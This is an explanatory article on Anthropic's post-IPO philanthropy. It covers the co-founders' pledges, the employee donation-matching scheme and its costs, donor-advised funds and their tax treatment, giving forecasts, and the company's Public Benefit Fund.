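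Another worry is *value drift*, a gradual change in what a person cares about. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that effective altruists have feared it for many years and that it "actually has happened, including with leading figures". Transformer gives the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, who spent heavily on private jets and a penthouse in the Bahamas. His promised grants failed mainly because his company collapsed and the money behind it came from fraud. Anthropic sells a real product, so he is not a very good guide to what its co-founders will do. Drift can also be much less dramatic, as when a person puts off giving year after year without ever deciding to keep the money.

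Callahan expects a slow start for much the same reason. He said very rich people tend to give modestly at first because "they're busy" and working out what to do with so much money takes time. He still thinks Anthropic's donors will keep their promises eventually, because he can't see what else they would do with such a fortune and questions whether they would leave $14 billion to a child.

A co-founder who gave away 80% of their shares at the IPO price would still have about $4 billion, so keeping the pledge would hardly affect how they live. But they might still want the money to leave billions to their children, as many rich families do, or to spend on a new company.

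Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, also expects Anthropic's employees to honour most of their pledges. He calls them "very smart and morally motivated". His trust is more persuasive than a friend's would be because he has been a harsh critic of effective altruism, but he is judging their character, and people of good character can still change their minds about what to do with $16 billion.

Marcus Abramovitch, an effective altruist, is much more doubtful about the co-founders, though he expects many ordinary employees to give generously. He argues that people very rarely keep such pledges, but he offers no figures. He wrote that he would be more impressed if the seven sold $1 billion of stock between them and gave it all away. They sold nearly twice that in the IPO, and apart from the gift that Bessent described, their plans for the proceeds are not publicly known.

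Abramovitch has also offered to bet, at even odds, that Dario Amodei will donate less than $1 billion before June 2027. Any gift to a 501(c)(3), a US charity that can receive tax-deductible donations, would count. This includes the charities that run donor-advised funds, so Amodei could donate $1 billion without any of the money reaching people in need. At the IPO price, $1 billion is about 12 million shares, or 5% of his holding. If the shares already in his donor-advised funds count, he has donated about two-fifths of that amount.

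The lock-up makes the target harder to reach. Bercea reports that the winter releases include some stock held by the co-founders' group. If Amodei gets a proportional part, he could have about 20 million shares free by early February, worth $1.7 billion at the IPO price, and a new gift of $1 billion would use up most of them. We would therefore learn little about whether he means to keep the pledge from a total below $1 billion by June, but one well above that would be strong evidence that he does.

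## How Anthropic matches its employees' donations

When an Anthropic employee donates shares, the company donates some too. For people who joined in 2024 or earlier, it adds three shares for every one they give, on up to half of an equity grant. For later hires, it adds one share for every one they give, on up to a quarter. The co-founders are not eligible, so the company adds nothing to their 80% pledge.

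Many American employers match donations, but usually in cash, one for one, and only up to a few thousand dollars a year. Anthropic caps its match at a fraction of the employee's shares, so the match can be worth millions of dollars. About half of the staff take part. Other shareholders bear most of the cost, because the company pays with new shares.

### From commitment to gift

When employees join, before any of their shares have vested, they choose how much of their share grant to commit to charity. As the shares vest, employees can transfer the committed part to a charity, often one that runs donor-advised funds, and Anthropic adds its match. Pollard reports that Anthropic works with providers of these funds, such as Daffy. Employees who have options normally have to buy the shares before giving them away.

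Once a charity owns the shares, the employee can't get them back. Press accounts don't explain whether an employee can reduce a commitment before then. Anyone who did would presumably lose the match on the shares they kept, so under the old terms the charity would lose four times the value of those shares.

Anthropic's donation matching is more formal than a typical staff perk and, unlike the co-founders' pledge, is backed by a contract. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it among the 14 material contracts that Anthropic filed with its prospectus, alongside office leases and a credit agreement.

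If an employee leaves early, charities lose the committed shares that have not vested. Suppose an employee on the old terms has a $10 million grant that vests over four years, commits half of it and leaves after two. If the commitment applies evenly to the shares as they vest, the employee gives $2.5 million and Anthropic adds $7.5 million. The total of $10 million is half of what charities would have received if the employee had stayed all four years.

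Committing early also offers some protection against value drift. It is probably easier to promise half of a grant that may turn out to be worthless than to give away $16 million you already have. But this protects only the shares an employee committed, and someone who committed 5% as a new hire may find it as hard as anyone else to give more once they are rich.

### The old and new terms

Canelakes says the three-for-one match applies to longer-serving staff and the one-for-one match to newer staff. Early hires therefore kept the better terms when Anthropic made the match less generous. The table shows what happens to a fully vested $10 million grant if the employee gives as much as the company will match, ignoring tax.

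| | Joined in 2024 or earlier | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Company shares for each share given | 3 | 1 |
| Most that the company will match | Half of the grant | A quarter of the grant |
| Employee gives | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Anthropic adds | $15 million | $2.5 million |
| Charities receive | $20 million | $5 million |
| Employee keeps | $5 million | $7.5 million |

Under the old terms, Anthropic can give charities up to one and a half times as much stock as it granted the employee, while under the new terms the limit is a quarter of the employee's grant. The change cut the company's maximum match per grant by five-sixths and the most that charities could receive, including the employee's own donation, by three-quarters.

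The lower ratio and the lower limit hurt charities equally. If Anthropic had cut only the ratio, charities could still have received $10 million, with $5 million from the employee and $5 million from the company. If it had cut only the limit, they could also have received $10 million, with $2.5 million from the employee and $7.5 million from the company.

Anthropic probably made the change to limit costs. It was hiring quickly, and a match worth 150% of every new grant would have become very expensive. Cost may also explain why the co-founders are not eligible. Matching half of their 1.69 billion shares at three for one would have required about 2.5 billion new shares, worth $210 billion at the IPO price and equal to 14% of the company.

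The company matches shares with shares, so the match ratio stays the same whatever happens to the price. For example, a grant worth $10 million at the February 2026 price is about 386,000 shares after the September split. Under the old terms, the maximum gift and match total 772,000 shares, worth $20 million at the February price and $64 million at the IPO price. Under the new terms, they total 193,000 shares, worth $5 million at the February price and $16 million at the IPO price.

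The match gives employees a strong reason to donate shares directly. If an employee on the old terms donates $1 million of committed shares, charities receive $4 million, including the match. If the employee sells the shares and donates the cash instead, charities receive at most $1 million, and less if the employee pays tax on the sale out of the proceeds.

Early hires can donate more than half of a grant, but Anthropic doesn't match anything above that limit. Many of the keenest donors will therefore probably stop at exactly half, as people often do when a scheme has a limit. Some will give more, especially if they have signed a pledge or see little use for the rest of the money.

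### What the charities hold

Pollard reports that Anthropic pays the match in Class N common stock. According to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, these shares have the same rights as the publicly traded Class A shares, except for voting and conversion. Class N shares carry no votes unless the law requires them, and they generally convert to Class A shares when the holder sells or transfers them to an unaffiliated party.

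The shares' lack of voting rights should not lower the price a charity can get for them, because the buyer receives ordinary Class A stock. Any price difference between the two classes would probably come from restrictions on when the holder can sell.

Anthropic matches donations in Class N stock, which lets it give charities large blocks of shares without giving them shareholder votes. The co-founders' special share already made a takeover by charities very unlikely, but Class N stock also protects the other shareholders, who divide the remaining votes. A matched share doesn't dilute their voting power until the charity sells it.

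The employee's own gift may well be voting stock, so one charity can hold both voting and nonvoting shares. Dario Amodei, for instance, holds proxies over donated shares, which would be pointless if those shares had no votes. Rijo reports that the proxies are irrevocable, so the two charities that own the stock can't take the votes back from him.

An employee may also gain influence over more money than they gave up. In most matching schemes, the employer's contribution goes to the charity the employee chose. If Anthropic's match likewise goes into the employee's donor-advised fund, an early hire who gives up $5 million can recommend grants for $20 million, while a later hire who gives up $5 million of a $20 million grant can recommend grants for $10 million. People who joined by 2024 will then have influence out of proportion to their number.

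### How many employees take part

Anthropic says that roughly half of its employees participate in the matching scheme, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). That is about 2,650 people in a workforce of about 5,300. Participation is high for a scheme that asks people to give up part of their pay, which suggests that interest in giving extends well beyond the few senior people with known ties to effective altruism.

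The participation figure comes from the company, which benefits from looking generous, but there is no particular reason to doubt it. A bigger limitation is that it counts people rather than shares, so an employee who commits 1% of a grant counts as much as one who commits half. With 50% participation, staff could be giving away a twentieth of their stock or a third of it.

The early hires matter most for the total. They are a minority of today's staff, but they received their shares when the price was much lower. A grant worth $1 million at the September 2025 price was worth $5.9 million at the IPO, while one worth $1 million at the May 2026 price was worth $1.4 million. Grants from 2024 and earlier have presumably grown more than either. Anthropic also matches each share an early hire gives with three more. If most early hires take part, the match could be very large even if later hires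 give little.

The participation figure doesn't show how much of the giving is due to the match either. Some employees would have donated half of their shares anyway, so the match adds company money without changing their own gift. Others may have joined mainly because it seemed wasteful to turn down three free shares for charity. The only obvious way to separate these effects would be to compare similar people hired shortly before and after the terms changed, using data that only Anthropic has.

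### What the match costs

When a company gives away its own shares, it records an expense equal to what the shares are worth at the time. The expense therefore rises with the share price, even if employees give the same number of shares as before. A match of 10 million shares would have cost about $141 million at the September 2025 price, $259 million in February 2026 and $830 million at the IPO. (The first two amounts may be a little high, because accountants often value a private company's ordinary shares below its preferred stock.)

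Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that this non-cash expense came to more than $660 million in the six months from October 2025 to March 2026. Anthropic's charitable contributions for all of 2025 were $540 million. Both figures include the last three months of 2025, so adding them would count some gifts twice.

The monthly average was about $110 million in the six-month period, compared with $45 million in 2025. The rise in Anthropic's share price may explain the whole increase, with employees giving no more shares per month than before. The price rose by more than 80% between the September and February funding rounds, after an even steeper rise earlier in 2025.

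The expense also gives a rough idea of how much employees themselves gave. Assuming the $660 million was all for matching, their gifts were worth about $220 million if every donor was on the old terms, or $660 million if every donor was on the new terms. The true figure is probably much closer to $220 million, since early hires had more vested shares to give. Including the match, charities would have received between about $0.9 billion and $1.3 billion of stock in those six months, at the prices of the time.

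We estimate that the $660 million match consisted of about 25 million shares at the February price, or about 47 million at the September price. If the charities had kept them all, those shares would have been worth between $2.1 billion and $3.9 billion at the IPO. The expense does not increase when the shares gain value, because Anthropic no longer owns them, so past gifts can be worth much more than its accounts show.

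### The effect on profit

The match is already large enough to visibly affect Anthropic's results. Spread evenly over two quarters, $660 million is $330 million a quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $567 million for the third, on revenue of $17 billion. Rijo attributes the loss to spending on computing power, not charity.

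At the IPO price, though, matching the same number of shares would have cost between $1.1 billion and $1.9 billion a quarter, more than the operating profit for the second quarter. This estimate assumes that employees give at a steady rate, which is unlikely during the lock-up. If Anthropic records the match when the gifts go through, the expense could be small over the winter and then jump in the second quarter.

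The timing could matter a lot even within a single quarter. A match of 10 million shares would have cost $828 million at the closing price on 25 November and $1.12 billion a week later, so Anthropic's reported profit could differ by $290 million without any change in its business.

Anthropic leaves the expense out of its adjusted profit, a figure companies publish alongside their official results that excludes certain costs. This is fairly reasonable, because the match uses no cash and so doesn't reduce what Anthropic can spend on chips or salaries. The size of the match also depends heavily on the share price and on when employees decide to give, neither of which helps an investor much in judging whether Claude makes money.

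But the match is still a cost to shareholders. Anthropic could have sold the same shares to investors for $660 million and donated the cash, which would have left its owners in about the same position. Leaving that donation out of a measure of profit would have seemed unreasonable. Technology companies often exclude share-based pay from adjusted profit too, and critics object for the same reason.

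I think the adjusted figure is useful for judging the business but misleading about what a share is worth. The match should also count for less in a long-term forecast than it does in the recent numbers, because Anthropic now offers new hires much less generous terms.

### How new shares dilute the other holders

When Anthropic sells a new share for $83 in a funding round, it gains $83 in cash, so existing shareholders are no worse off if the price is fair. Giving a new share to a charity under the match also dilutes their holdings, but brings in no cash to make up for it.

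The match has had little effect on shareholders so far. The $660 million expense covered 25–47 million shares, roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of the company in February 2026. A shareholder with $10,000 of stock lost about $17 to $32 to the match over six months, while the stock's price rose by far more.

The eventual dilution could be much greater. Compton's news report valued employees' shares at $232 billion around the time of the IPO. If all of those employees gave the maximum under the new terms, Anthropic would have to issue shares worth $58 billion, or about 4% of the company. Under the old terms, it would have to issue $348 billion worth, or 23%. An investor who owned 1% of Anthropic would be left with about 0.96% in the first case and 0.81% in the second.

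The real figure should be well below the higher one, because about half of the staff don't take part, many who do are on the new terms, and some will have committed less than the maximum. Anthropic has also issued part of the match already, and its fully diluted share count may include some of what it still owes. If so, the $1.5 trillion valuation already accounts for that part. I'd guess the remaining match will dilute shareholders by a few percent over several years, which is less than the roughly 6% that the IPO shares represent.

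Shareholders may benefit in return, since the match may lead candidates who want to give money away to accept a lower salary or choose Anthropic over a rival. Especially under the old terms, it offered these candidates something few other employers could. It is hard to say how much this saved the company.

The best evidence of what investors think of the match is the price they paid for the stock. Weinberg wrote that the match was a big bill for shareholders, and anyone considering the IPO could read the matching plan among the exhibits to the prospectus. Even so, demand was strong enough to push the price above the proposed range, so the match evidently did not keep investors away. They may still have disliked it, since a cost of a few percent is easy to miss in the price of a stock that moved by more than that on most of its first days of trading.

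## Donor-advised funds, tax and the wait before charities are paid

Anthropic employees who give away shares often put them in a donor-advised fund (DAF) and choose the recipients later. The donor can claim a tax deduction right away. A charity gets nothing until the fund has sold the shares and the donor has picked a recipient, and federal law sets no deadline for either step. American DAFs as a whole pay out about a quarter of their assets each year.

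### From gift to grant

The charity that runs a donor-advised fund, called the *sponsor*, becomes the legal owner of whatever the donor puts in. The donor keeps only the right to advise on grants and usually on investments. Sponsors follow nearly all of this advice, but they check that each recipient is a genuine charity and refuse grants that would benefit the donor personally.

Daffy, one of the sponsors that Anthropic works with, explains in *For the First Time, Companies Can Match Employee Giving* that it keeps private shares in the employee's account until an event such as a listing makes it possible to sell them. Daffy typically sells listed shares and reinvests the money, tax-free, in a portfolio the employee chooses. An employer's match goes into the same account.

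A fund usually needs the company's permission to accept private shares. Daffy's *Private Stock Donation Program* lists board approval as the second of five steps, before anyone asks employees whether they want to give. Fidelity Charitable, Vanguard Charitable and other large sponsors also take private stock, but decide case by case.

Employees of Figma, a design software company, set aside nearly a million shares through Daffy before its 2025 IPO. Daffy's *How the Figma IPO is a $100M Win for Charity* values the gifts at more than $100 a share. The IPO price was $33. The shares closed at $115.50 on the first day and were below $40 by the end of the year, so the amount available for charities depended heavily on when Daffy could sell.

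### The Anthropic shares already in these accounts

Nobody has published a total for the Anthropic stock in donor-advised funds, but the cost of the company's match allows a rough estimate. Canelakes cites TechCrunch figures of $23 billion for employees' pledges and $53 billion for the match, both at $95 a share. The match is about 2.3 times employees' pledges.

If that ratio also held for the $660 million matching expense between October 2025 and March 2026, employees and the company together gave about $950 million of stock in those six months. That stock amounts to 36–67 million shares, depending on when the gifts went through, and was worth $3.3–6.2 billion on 4 December. Gifts in other months would add to this, but some of the shares may have gone straight to charities.

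The pledges and the match total about 800 million shares, so most of the promised stock has probably not reached any fund yet. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that money will reach donor-advised funds around the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest. That seems right for most of the money.

The funds have also struggled to sell the shares they already own. In the February 2026 tender offer, they could sell only about $250 million of Anthropic stock in total, according to an informal estimate from March that relies partly on private information. Employees wanted their funds to sell more, but either Anthropic or a sponsor capped the amount. By the same estimate, employees sold about $5 billion of their own shares.

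At the tender price, $250 million was about 9.6 million shares, which would have been worth $801 million at the IPO. The cap kept cash from charities in spring 2026, but by luck it left the funds with more stock that later tripled in price. *Most donors get risk wrong* cites research by Hendrik Bessembinder on about 26,000 American stocks since 1926, most of which returned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills. Most of the funds' remaining Anthropic shares probably can't be sold until spring 2027, so charities still bear the risk of holding a single stock.

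*Proposal Anthropic equity swap* suggested a way to avoid the wait. An employee would put shares in an account at Manifund, a charitable funding platform. An outside donor would give cash to the employee's chosen charity and benefit from the shares once they could be sold. As of April 2025, Anthropic was not very interested and was working on a different arrangement for donor-advised funds. An employee who swapped shares then would have helped a charity sooner but missed a large rise in their value.

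### The tax on selling shares and on giving them

Suppose an unmarried employee in California earns $4 million in 2026 from salary and newly vested shares. They also have $1 million of Anthropic shares that cost them almost nothing and that they have owned for more than a year.

If the employee sells the older shares, they owe 37.1% of the gain in tax:

- 20% is the top federal rate on long-term capital gains, which applies to a single person's taxable income above $545,500 in 2026.
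- 3.8% is the federal net investment income tax.
- 13.3% is California's top rate, including a 1% surcharge on income above $1 million. California taxes capital gains like wages.

If employees give the shares to a charity instead, nobody pays capital gains tax, because the charity is exempt when it sells them. The employees can still deduct the shares' full value. The table compares the results.

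| | Sell and keep the money | Sell and give $1 million in cash | Give the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity receives | nothing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Tax on the gain | $371,000 | $371,000 | nothing |
| Federal tax saved by the deduction | nothing | $341,000 | $343,000 |
| California tax saved by the deduction | nothing | about $95,000 | about $103,000 |
| Employee ends up with | $629,000 | about $65,000 | about $446,000 |

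(The California savings are lower than 13.3% of the gift because the state reduces deductions for people with high incomes. The table assumes that the employee has no other large deductions.)

The charity gets the same amount from cash as from shares, but the employee is about $381,000 better off giving the shares. Compared with selling the shares and keeping the money, the employee gives up about $183,000 to give a charity $1 million. The government forgoes the other $817,000.

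*Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) puts the public subsidy for very rich donors at up to 73 cents per dollar donated, and argues that the tax code turns philanthropy into a way of defending wealth. But these figures assume that the donor would otherwise have sold the shares. If the donor had kept them until death, nobody would have paid tax on the gain, because heirs are taxed only on gains after the death. In that case the subsidy in the example is about 45 cents.

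Giving shares directly has a smaller tax advantage for employees whose stock came from restricted stock units. They owe income tax on the shares' full value when they receive them, so only a later rise in price counts as a capital gain. If they give the shares away within a year, they generally cannot deduct that rise.

### Limits on the deduction

Two tax changes in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 took effect in 2026, and the table includes both. Donors who itemise their deductions can now deduct only the part of their giving above 0.5% of their *adjusted gross income* (total income before most deductions). In the example, this removes $20,000 of the deduction for the gift of shares. People in the 37% tax bracket also save at most 35 cents for each dollar they deduct.

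The new law's 0.5% rule favors giving a large sum in one year over spreading it across several. An employee who earned $4 million every year would lose $20,000 of deductions by giving $1 million at once, but $80,000 by spreading it over four years. This gives donors another reason to use a donor-advised fund, which lets them take the deduction in one year and send the money to charities over the next four.

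Besides the 35-cent cap, a separate limit sets how much donors can deduct each year relative to their income. For gifts to public charities, including donor-advised funds, that limit is 60% of adjusted gross income for cash and 30% for shares held for more than a year. Donors can carry any excess forward for up to five years.

The 30% limit can leave most of a large deduction unused. An employee who earns $600,000 a year and gives $5 million of shares can deduct at most $180,000 a year, or $1.08 million over six years. The remaining $3.9 million produces no tax saving. If the employee also sold $5 million of shares with a low cost basis in the year of the gift, the limit for that year would be $1.68 million.

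The best time to give is therefore a year of very high income, which for many Anthropic employees may be 2026. At many private companies, restricted stock units become taxable when the company lists. If Anthropic's did, employees face a large tax bill for 2026, and because of the lock-up, most of their deductions will come too late to reduce it. Those who sold shares on the first trading day could still give the cash in December and deduct it under the higher 60% limit.

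### How donors value the shares

The value of a gift of freely traded shares is the average of the stock's highest and lowest prices on the day the donor gives them. Donors don't need an appraisal, but two colleagues who give the same number of Anthropic shares a week apart can get very different deductions.

A donor who claims a deduction of more than $10,000 for private shares needs an independent appraisal. Appraisers often apply a discount to ordinary shares, but the price in the February tender offer would have supported a high valuation. Listed shares that the donor cannot yet sell also need an appraisal, and the restriction generally lowers their value.

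Mistakes in donating private shares can increase the donor's taxes. In a 2023 case, the US Tax Court ruled against a man who gave shares to Fidelity Charitable two days before his company was sold. He owed tax on the gain because the sale was practically certain by then, and he lost the deduction because his appraisal was defective. Employees who want to donate shares before a tender offer therefore need to do so well before their sale is settled.

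The tax rules also made donor-advised funds a better fit than private foundations for Anthropic's staff before the listing. Donors who give private shares to a foundation can generally deduct only what they paid for them, which may be close to nothing. They can deduct the full value of freely traded shares given to a foundation, up to 20% of income, so the co-founders may find foundations more attractive once they can trade their stock freely.

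### How quickly the money leaves

*The annual DAF report 2025* (Heist, Vance-McMullen and colleagues, 2025) used sponsors' tax filings to measure donor-advised funds across the United States. Its figures, as quoted by TaxProf Blog, show that 3.56 million accounts held a total of $326 billion in 2024. Donors put in $89.6 billion that year, and the funds granted $64.9 billion.

The payout rate was 25.3%, according to BriefGlance's *Vanguard Charitable Hits $3.9B Record Amid Donor-Advised Fund Boom*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy gives rates of 24.1% for 2022 and 23.9% for 2023, calculated by dividing each year's grants by the assets at the end of the previous year. An account that paid out 25% of its balance each year, with no growth or new gifts, would distribute 76% of its initial balance in five years.

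The formula makes fast-growing sponsors look better because it counts grants from this year's gifts but not the gifts themselves. BriefGlance's *Charityvest's Record Growth Signals Shift in Modern Philanthropy* reports a payout rate of 118% for Charityvest in 2025. Comparing grants with the money coming in gives a much less impressive result.

| | Donors put in | Funds granted | Grants as a share of money put in |
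|---|---|---|---|
| All US funds, 2024 | $89.6 billion | $64.9 billion | 72% |
| Charityvest, 2025 | $265 million | $119 million | 45% |
| Daffy, 2025 | $470 million | $125 million | 27% |

This second measure makes growing sponsors look slower to pay charities than they are, since a donor who opens an account in December may not choose a charity until spring. Daffy's grants more than tripled in 2025 while contributions slightly more than doubled, according to Chariot, a payments company for donor-advised funds. Daffy's low percentage means that most of what its members set aside in 2025 had not reached a charity by the end of the year, but given this growth, it doesn't show that they are hoarding money.

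### Whether the funds delay giving

*AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* (Allardice and Goldberg, 2026) warns that new AI donors will open an account, take the deduction and put off deciding where to give. Nick Allardice runs GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and David Goldberg founded Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Both organisations would benefit if donors moved faster, but Allardice and Goldberg's point about incentives is convincing, because sponsors usually charge fees on the money they hold and so earn less when donors give it away.

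They also point out that a substantial part of the reported grants goes from one donor-advised fund to another. These transfers raise the payout rate without helping anybody. Some accounts have also made no grants for years, which the average payout rate doesn't show. A minimum payout rule could target these accounts.

In SSIR's *The Case for Ranking Donor-Advised Funds*, Robert Foster objects that the funds' assets are growing faster than their grants. He would publicly rank sponsors by the share of assets they pay out. But in 2024, donors put in about $25 billion more than the funds granted, while assets rose by about $70 billion. Investment gains explain most of the difference, so the growth is weak evidence that donors have lost interest in giving. A ranking based on the usual payout formula would also reward sponsors like Charityvest simply for growing fast.

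Sponsors can reply that 25% is far more than private foundations pay out. *Biggest foundations barely donate enough to charity* (Cohn, 2026) reports that foundations must distribute about 5% of their assets a year and that the largest barely exceed that. This is a good reply to people who think a foundation would be quicker, but a weaker one to critics who would prefer donors to give directly to working charities. Charities are receiving more from donor-advised funds. *5 takeaways from the 2026 DAF Fundraising Report* (Uchida, 2026) found that income from the funds grew faster than income from any other source at 54 national nonprofits.

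Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, said in a company announcement that people give more when they set money aside in advance. That is plausible, but Daffy's rapid growth doesn't prove it, because its members may already have been unusually keen to give. Nash also told Pollard that he expects people in AI to give faster than earlier generations, since they can already see the technology's effects.

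National averages are a poor guide to a group of busy people who may each suddenly have millions of dollars to give away. Employees who already know which charity they want to support can give listed shares directly to it and get the same deduction, if the charity accepts stock. The money that stays longest in donor-advised funds will therefore probably come from the employees who are least sure where to give it.

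## How much money there could be, and when

Anthropic's co-founders and employees could plausibly give charities about $11 billion a year for ten years, including the company's match. The amount could be as low as about $2.5 billion a year or as high as $37 billion, and it depends most on how quickly people give. Anthropic has also put shares worth $70 billion into its new Public Benefit Fund, but it still owns the fund and has not said when it will spend the money.

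### Forecasts before the listing

One informal estimate dates from early 2025, when Anthropic was about to raise money at a valuation of $60 billion. Its author, who was designing a matching scheme for another organisation, multiplied a few round numbers:

- Founders and employees own 30% of the company, or $18 billion.
- Half of that has vested, which leaves $9 billion.
- 20% of people donate. Their shares are worth $1.8 billion.
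- They give away 20% of those shares, or $360 million.
- They do so over four years, at $90 million a year.

A one-for-one match would raise the total to $180 million a year, and a three-for-one match to $360 million. The author thought this was conservative, but someone else replied that it was very optimistic to expect a fifth of employees to give a fifth of their shares.

The percentages have remained fairly accurate. At the IPO price, the co-founders and employees together hold about $372 billion of stock, a quarter of the company. Employees' pledges are worth $23 billion at $95 a share, according to the TechCrunch figure that Canelakes cites. That is nearly 9% of employees' stock, compared with the 4% implied by the 2025 estimate.

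The valuation changed far more. At $1.5 trillion, the same percentages give $2.25 billion a year before matching, which is 25 times the original figure.

The author also offered to bet, at even odds, that employees and founders would donate more than $400 million of stock within four years, not counting Anthropic's match. If the company contributed about $2.30 for each dollar employees gave, its matching expense suggests that employees alone gave roughly $380 million between January 2025 and March 2026. Most of that probably went into donor-advised funds, so working charities may have received much less.

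In December 2025, effective altruists debated whether to donate more before the Anthropic money arrived, and two of them made very different forecasts. One assumed that employees with EA views owned at most $20 billion of stock, that 75% of them would follow through, and that they would give away half. That comes to $7.5 billion, or about $500 million a year if spread over 20 years with interest.

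The other forecaster expected only $250 million to $1 billion in total, with perhaps $100 million in the first few years and much less later. This forecaster argued that hardly anybody gives away half of their wealth, and recalled a survey in which even people who chose a well-paid job in order to donate typically gave about 5% of their income. Much of the stock also belongs to senior people, who the forecaster guessed are more selfish than average.

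These are sensible reasons to doubt a promise, but the lower forecast was nearly out of date when it was published. Anthropic's match cost $541 million in 2025 alone, about 4% of its operating expenses according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The employees' own gifts bring the year's total to perhaps $780 million. The forecaster had assumed that employees would give like ordinary donors, but they had already committed shares when they joined, in return for up to three times as much from Anthropic.

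Another participant pointed this out at the time and was more worried that busy employees would put off choosing charities. That worry still looks reasonable.

A March 2026 forecast predicted no large-scale giving before an IPO, then giving on at least the scale of Coefficient Giving, starting three to nine months after the listing. With the listing in November, that means a start between February and August 2027. The forecast estimated that stock worth about a tenth of the company would likely go to philanthropy, or $100 billion if the company is worth $1 trillion, but its author called the underlying numbers wild guesses.

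The timing fits the lock-up well, but the predicted valuation of about $900 billion for a listing at the end of the year was again too low.

### Ransohoff's $37 billion a year

The most widely quoted forecast comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at Stripe. According to Pollard, she wrote in May 2026 that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. The forecast counts money from Anthropic's founders, Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

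The table approximates her total from the valuations of the time, but the breakdown is not hers. It uses Anthropic's May share price of $58.90, OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion and the latest estimate of employees' pledges, and assumes that each donor gives away a tenth of the original amount every year.

| Source | Stock intended for charity | A tenth each year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $222 billion | $22 billion |
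| Anthropic's co-founders | $79 billion | $8 billion |
| Anthropic's employees, with the match | $47 billion | $5 billion |
| Together | $348 billion | $35 billion |

By this estimate, nearly two-thirds of the $37 billion a year is unrelated to Anthropic. Citing the full sum as money from Anthropic's staff therefore probably overstates her forecast by a factor of almost three.

The OpenAI Foundation also differs from other donors because it is a charity that already owns its shares, so no one has to keep a personal promise before the money becomes charitable. It still has to decide how fast to spend. At 5% a year, the usual minimum for American private foundations, its part would be $11 billion rather than $22 billion.

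Olson values the foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion, which matches an older valuation of the company at $500 billion. The table's much higher figure is better for a comparison with Anthropic, though it also comes from a private funding round.

Ransohoff forecasts "intended" giving, meaning what donors would give if they kept their promises at a steady pace. A forecast of actual giving would have to be lower, to allow for people who change their minds or wait. To illustrate the scale, she uses a round $50 billion a year, which would pay for a hundred organisations the size of GiveWell.

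### Adding up the promises

Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", as ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reported in October. The company gave no full breakdown, but the other published figures come close to it:

- The Public Benefit Fund has 5%, measured against the share count on 30 June.
- The co-founders' pledge covers about 8%.
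- Employees' pledges and the match cover a little under 5%.

These add up to nearly 18%. The rest may be shares that employees have already given away, or TechCrunch may have underestimated the pledges. Anthropic may also have rounded up.

TechCrunch's total of $156 billion, at $95 a share, includes the Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledges and the match, but not the co-founders' pledges. Canelakes recalculated it as $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November and $136 billion at the IPO price. The same calculation gives about $151 billion at the price on 4 December. The co-founders have pledged another $112 billion, which brings the total at the IPO price to $248 billion.

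Canelakes calculates that the $144 billion equals nearly a quarter of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. That is correct but easy to misread, because the $144 billion is in shares that people might give away over decades. Its effect on any one year of American giving would be far smaller.

More than half of TechCrunch's total is the company's own fund. Employees have pledged $23 billion, or 15% of the total. If every pledged share is matched with either three shares or one, an average match of 2.3 means that about two-thirds of the pledged stock belongs to people on the old three-to-one terms.

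### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The company might use it for large donations to traditional nonprofits or for direct payments to specific groups of people. The announcement's one detailed example is workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem, and wrote that "bolder approaches may be needed".

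This money comes from the company, so all shareholders bear the cost. It does not count towards the co-founders' pledge, and employees have no more say over it than other shareholders do.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, rather than a 501(c)(3) charity. Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving. A 501(c)(3) charity can't make payments that serve no charitable purpose, and a private foundation generally can't own more than 20% of a single business. An ordinary company faces neither limit, but unlike a private foundation, it also has no minimum payout and doesn't have to publish a list of its grants.

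Anthropic owns the fund, so it has not yet given anything away by moving shares into it. According to Token Runner, which discloses that it is built with Claude, the prospectus counts the fund's shares as legally outstanding but not as outstanding for accounting purposes while the subsidiary holds them. This is like moving savings into a second account labelled "charity". Spending the money on something else would be embarrassing, but it still belongs to the owner.

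#### How the fund can grow

The fund began with 846,840,960 non-voting Class N shares, the same class that Anthropic uses for its match. They made up 5% of the fully diluted total on 30 June. Sataua calculated that they were worth $50 billion at the last private price and $70 billion at the IPO. Anthropic issued more shares between 30 June and the IPO, which reduced the stake to about 4.7% of the company.

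Anthropic's board may issue up to 2% of the company in new shares each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the IPO price of $83. The first two milestones are $124.50 and $186.75. To meet a milestone, the shares must close above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and their average price over the ten days before the new issue must also be above it.

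The table shows the fund's size if the board adds the full 2% both times, the fund spends nothing, and Anthropic issues no other shares.

| | Share price | Fund's shares | Value of the fund | Value of the company | Fund's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the IPO | $83.00 | 0.85 billion | $70 billion | $1.5 trillion | 4.7% |
| After one step | $124.50 | 1.21 billion | $150 billion | $2.3 trillion | 6.6% |
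| After two steps | $186.75 | 1.58 billion | $294 billion | $3.5 trillion | 8.4% |

The original shares would be worth $158 billion at the second milestone. The other $136 billion would come from new shares, which would reduce everyone else's percentage of the company by about 4%. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the escalating stock awards that technology companies often give their executives, and says it is directing that equity to public benefit instead.

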